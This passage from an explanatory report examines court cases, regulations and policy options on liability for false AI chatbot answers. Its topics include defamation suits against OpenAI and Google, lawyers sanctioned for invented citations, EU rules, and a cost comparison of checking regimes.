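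The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it left open whether the airline could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot. But the reasoning suits this kind of case, because Air Canada wrote the fare policy and could check an answer against it more easily than the customer or an outside developer could.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 the court ruled against him before trial, giving three independent reasons.

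The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and knew from experience that it sometimes invented things. The version he used also had a knowledge cutoff before the lawsuit. Within about 90 minutes, he established that the accusation was false.

The second was that Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done to prevent the error. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", which in American law means the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters offered no contrary evidence.

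The third was that Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

Walters had warned against giving disclaimers too much weight, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" (Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025). This is a good objection to a general rule that warnings excuse falsehoods, but a weaker one to the result in this case, because the only reader had good reasons to doubt the answer and soon rejected it.

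In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) adds that such warnings may count for less as people come to trust AI more. The same could happen as models improve, because users who rarely see errors have less reason to expect them.

The court's reasoning on fault also affects whether developers would want to build a checker. Walters couldn't identify a standard precaution that OpenAI had failed to take. If most developers checked accusations against named people, a future plaintiff could point to that practice, so a company might hesitate to help set a standard that could later be used against it. But the court also counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company had tried to reduce errors, which gives each developer a reason to do the same.

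### Later defamation cases

The facts of the Munich case were worse for the developer. When someone searched for one of the publishers' names with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the summary began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different company, and the warning didn't mention the publishers. An entailment test should have caught this error, because none of the linked pages connected the publishers to such practices.

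On May 28, 2026, the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, suggests that the decision could apply to every AI answer engine if it is upheld. But the decision is an interim order from a regional court, and Google said in June that it would appeal (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026).

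The judges also noted that a duty to examine a summary might begin only when someone complains about it, so the ruling may not require checking by default. They didn't have to decide, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google still had not compared the summary with its sources. Even a duty that began only with a complaint would be a real burden, because the court did not limit it to obvious violations, the limit German law sets for ordinary search results.

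The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements that he says its AI systems made between August and October 2025, including false accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The ruling doesn't decide whether Google is liable, because at this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether he could possibly win.

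Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams pointed out that the Georgia court decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence. She had no record of which warnings Google's users saw, or how prominent they were, so she left the question of their effect for later. Starbuck also says he told Google about the problem before the 22 statements appeared. If he proves that the responsible people knew and did nothing, he will have the kind of evidence of fault that Walters lacked.

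One of Starbuck's allegations shows how little support a claim needs at this stage. He cites output from Google's AI stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 people. Google objected that he was relying on a system he accuses of constant fabrication. Adams accepted the figure as possible for now, but it would be poor evidence at trial unless Google's own records supported it.

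Starbuck settled a similar case against Meta in 2025. The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google over a false statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result, so it may be able to show the financial harm that Walters could not. Lambert reports in *Defamation in the AI Age* that the company asked in July 2025 to return the case from federal to state court.

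Section 230, a 1996 federal law, often shields American websites from liability for what other people post. *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that the law doesn't protect content an AI generates. If courts agree, developers will have to defend libel suits over that content under ordinary defamation law. Those suits will probably encourage developers mainly to check accusations against real people, and give them very little reason to check details such as dates.

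### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts have been much quicker to hold lawyers responsible than developers. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who cites a case that a chatbot invented has failed to make that inquiry.

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, maintains a database of these cases. It contained 2,334 on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database generally covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). It leaves out mere allegations and can't include fabrications that no judge noticed, so its count is a minimum.

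Lawyers who file false citations generated by AI can face severe penalties. A New York federal judge ended a lawyer's case over false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in another lawyer's filings, and Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that he was fined and referred to the state bar. In Canada, a lawyer has to pay Ontario's law society C$31,150 in costs, which an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) says is the highest such figure in the country.

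The number of cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace the fourth-quarter total would be about 200, although the database probably doesn't include some recent decisions yet.

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, developers may have done more to reduce the problem than judges have by punishing lawyers. But lawyers have also had three years of well-publicised sanctions to learn from, and the figures don't show how much of the decline is due to each cause.

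Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem, given how many cases courts handle. Even so, the sanctions are fair. A lawyer is paid to check citations and usually has access to a legal database. A person without a lawyer may have neither the training nor the access, and a chatbot that checks whether cited cases exist would help them much more than the threat of a fine.

### What European rules require

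The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and their providers to state that level in the instructions. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, grading students, assessing credit and helping judges research the law, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as many medical devices.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider's duties depend heavily on what it intends the system to do. A tool sold for recommending drug doses may be high-risk, while a general chatbot that answers questions about doses usually isn't. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as documenting their models and publishing a summary of their training data, but the Act doesn't require them to verify individual answers.

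Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay matters to companies that sell hiring or medical software but makes little difference to ordinary chatbots, which these duties don't cover.

The Act also does little for someone a chatbot has already harmed. The Munich court noted that the Act lets people complain to a market regulator but leaves other legal remedies to existing law.

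Data protection law covers more chatbots, but only errors in personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is wrong. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI on this basis.

The first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could block information about the person but could not correct the date. The second, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

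noyb argued that a small warning about possible mistakes doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy. The difficulty is deciding what "every reasonable step" means for a model that has no list of facts to correct. A check on the draft would be one such step, because it can stop a false accusation without changing the model. The GDPR protects only living people, however, so the Munich publishers could not rely on it.

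The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers physical harm. Member countries have to put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

The damage it covers is limited to:

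- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- the loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work.

The list doesn't include damage to someone's reputation or purely financial losses, such as Moffatt's airfare. The directive therefore matters most for answers that could injure someone.

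It is uncertain whether the directive would cover a wrong drug dose from a chatbot. Its preamble excludes information as such from the meaning of "product". An Austrian newspaper published advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but in 2021 the EU's highest court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

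A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information. The injured user could reply that the defect is in the software that generated it. The user's argument seems better, because a chatbot's function is to generate answers, while the newspaper only printed a writer's advice. Until a court decides, developers can't be sure whether the directive covers such an answer.

### American proposals

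American lawmakers have focused more on who pays for harm than on checking. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. Plaintiffs would have a clearer way to argue in court that a failed search is a product defect, as the Tow Center describes it, but they would still have to prove harm. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

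Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. That rules out the position that the Canadian tribunal attributed to Air Canada, but plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case. A 2025 New York bill proposed going further by preventing a chatbot's owner from disclaiming liability for false information that causes financial loss or other demonstrable harm.

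States can also challenge misleading claims about accuracy. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold software for summarising hospital records. The company had advertised a rate of severe hallucinations below one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would explain what they meant and how it calculated them.

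### Four policies compared

A government could require checking by default, require it only for risky answers, require companies to publish their error rates, or rely on lawsuits after harm occurs. These policies lead to different results for a question about a drug's maximum dose and one about a film's release date.

Suppose a chatbot answers a million different questions of each kind, with one claim per answer, and 1% of the claims are false. As in earlier examples, the checker catches 80% of false claims, wrongly flags 5% of true ones and costs 1.7 cents per claim.

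| Policy | Drug doses | Film release dates |
|---|---|---|
| Checking by default everywhere | Catches 8,000 of 10,000 errors for $17,000 | Catches 8,000 of 10,000 errors for $17,000 |
| Checking by level of risk | Catches about 7,700 errors for $16,300, if the system recognises 96% of dose questions | No check required |
| Published error rates | Buyers can compare products, but no check required | Few users would look |
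| Liability alone | The company checks if it expects wrong doses to cost it enough | Almost nobody would sue |

Checking everything protects users most, but half of the money goes to checking film dates. It also wrongly flags 49,500 true claims in each group. When it flags a dose, the system could refer the user to a pharmacist or the drug's official label, which is a reasonable inconvenience for avoiding thousands of wrong doses. For films, so many false alarms would be a nuisance with little benefit.

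Checking answers by level of risk saves almost all the money that would go on checking answers about films, and loses only a little protection for people asking about doses. Its weak point is the program that decides which questions are risky. The 96% is roughly the rate for Forcha and colleagues' filter, whose misses were mostly on one topic. A regulator would therefore have to test the program separately on each kind of dangerous question, such as children's doses.

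Requiring companies to publish error rates costs far less to enforce and leaves them free to choose how to improve. The rates would help a hospital choose between products, but not a patient who has already received a wrong answer. Companies would also have to publish a separate rate for each subject, since a low average could come from easy questions about films. The Pieces case shows why companies would need to use the same definitions and tests.

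Liability alone gives companies the most freedom, but its effect depends on how often harm leads to a successful lawsuit. Under these assumptions, catching one error costs about $2.13. If one wrong dose in 10,000 costs the company $100,000 in court, each wrong dose costs it $10 on average, so checking saves the company money. If only one in 100,000 does, the average is $1, and the company saves money by leaving the errors in. This lower rate is quite plausible even if the total harm is large, because many patients would never learn that a chatbot's answer had caused their injury.

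Of the four, checking by level of risk handles these two questions best, but it would need to cover more than medicine. Most people who have sued developers over fabrications objected to false accusations, so it should also require a source check before a chatbot accuses a named person or company of a crime.
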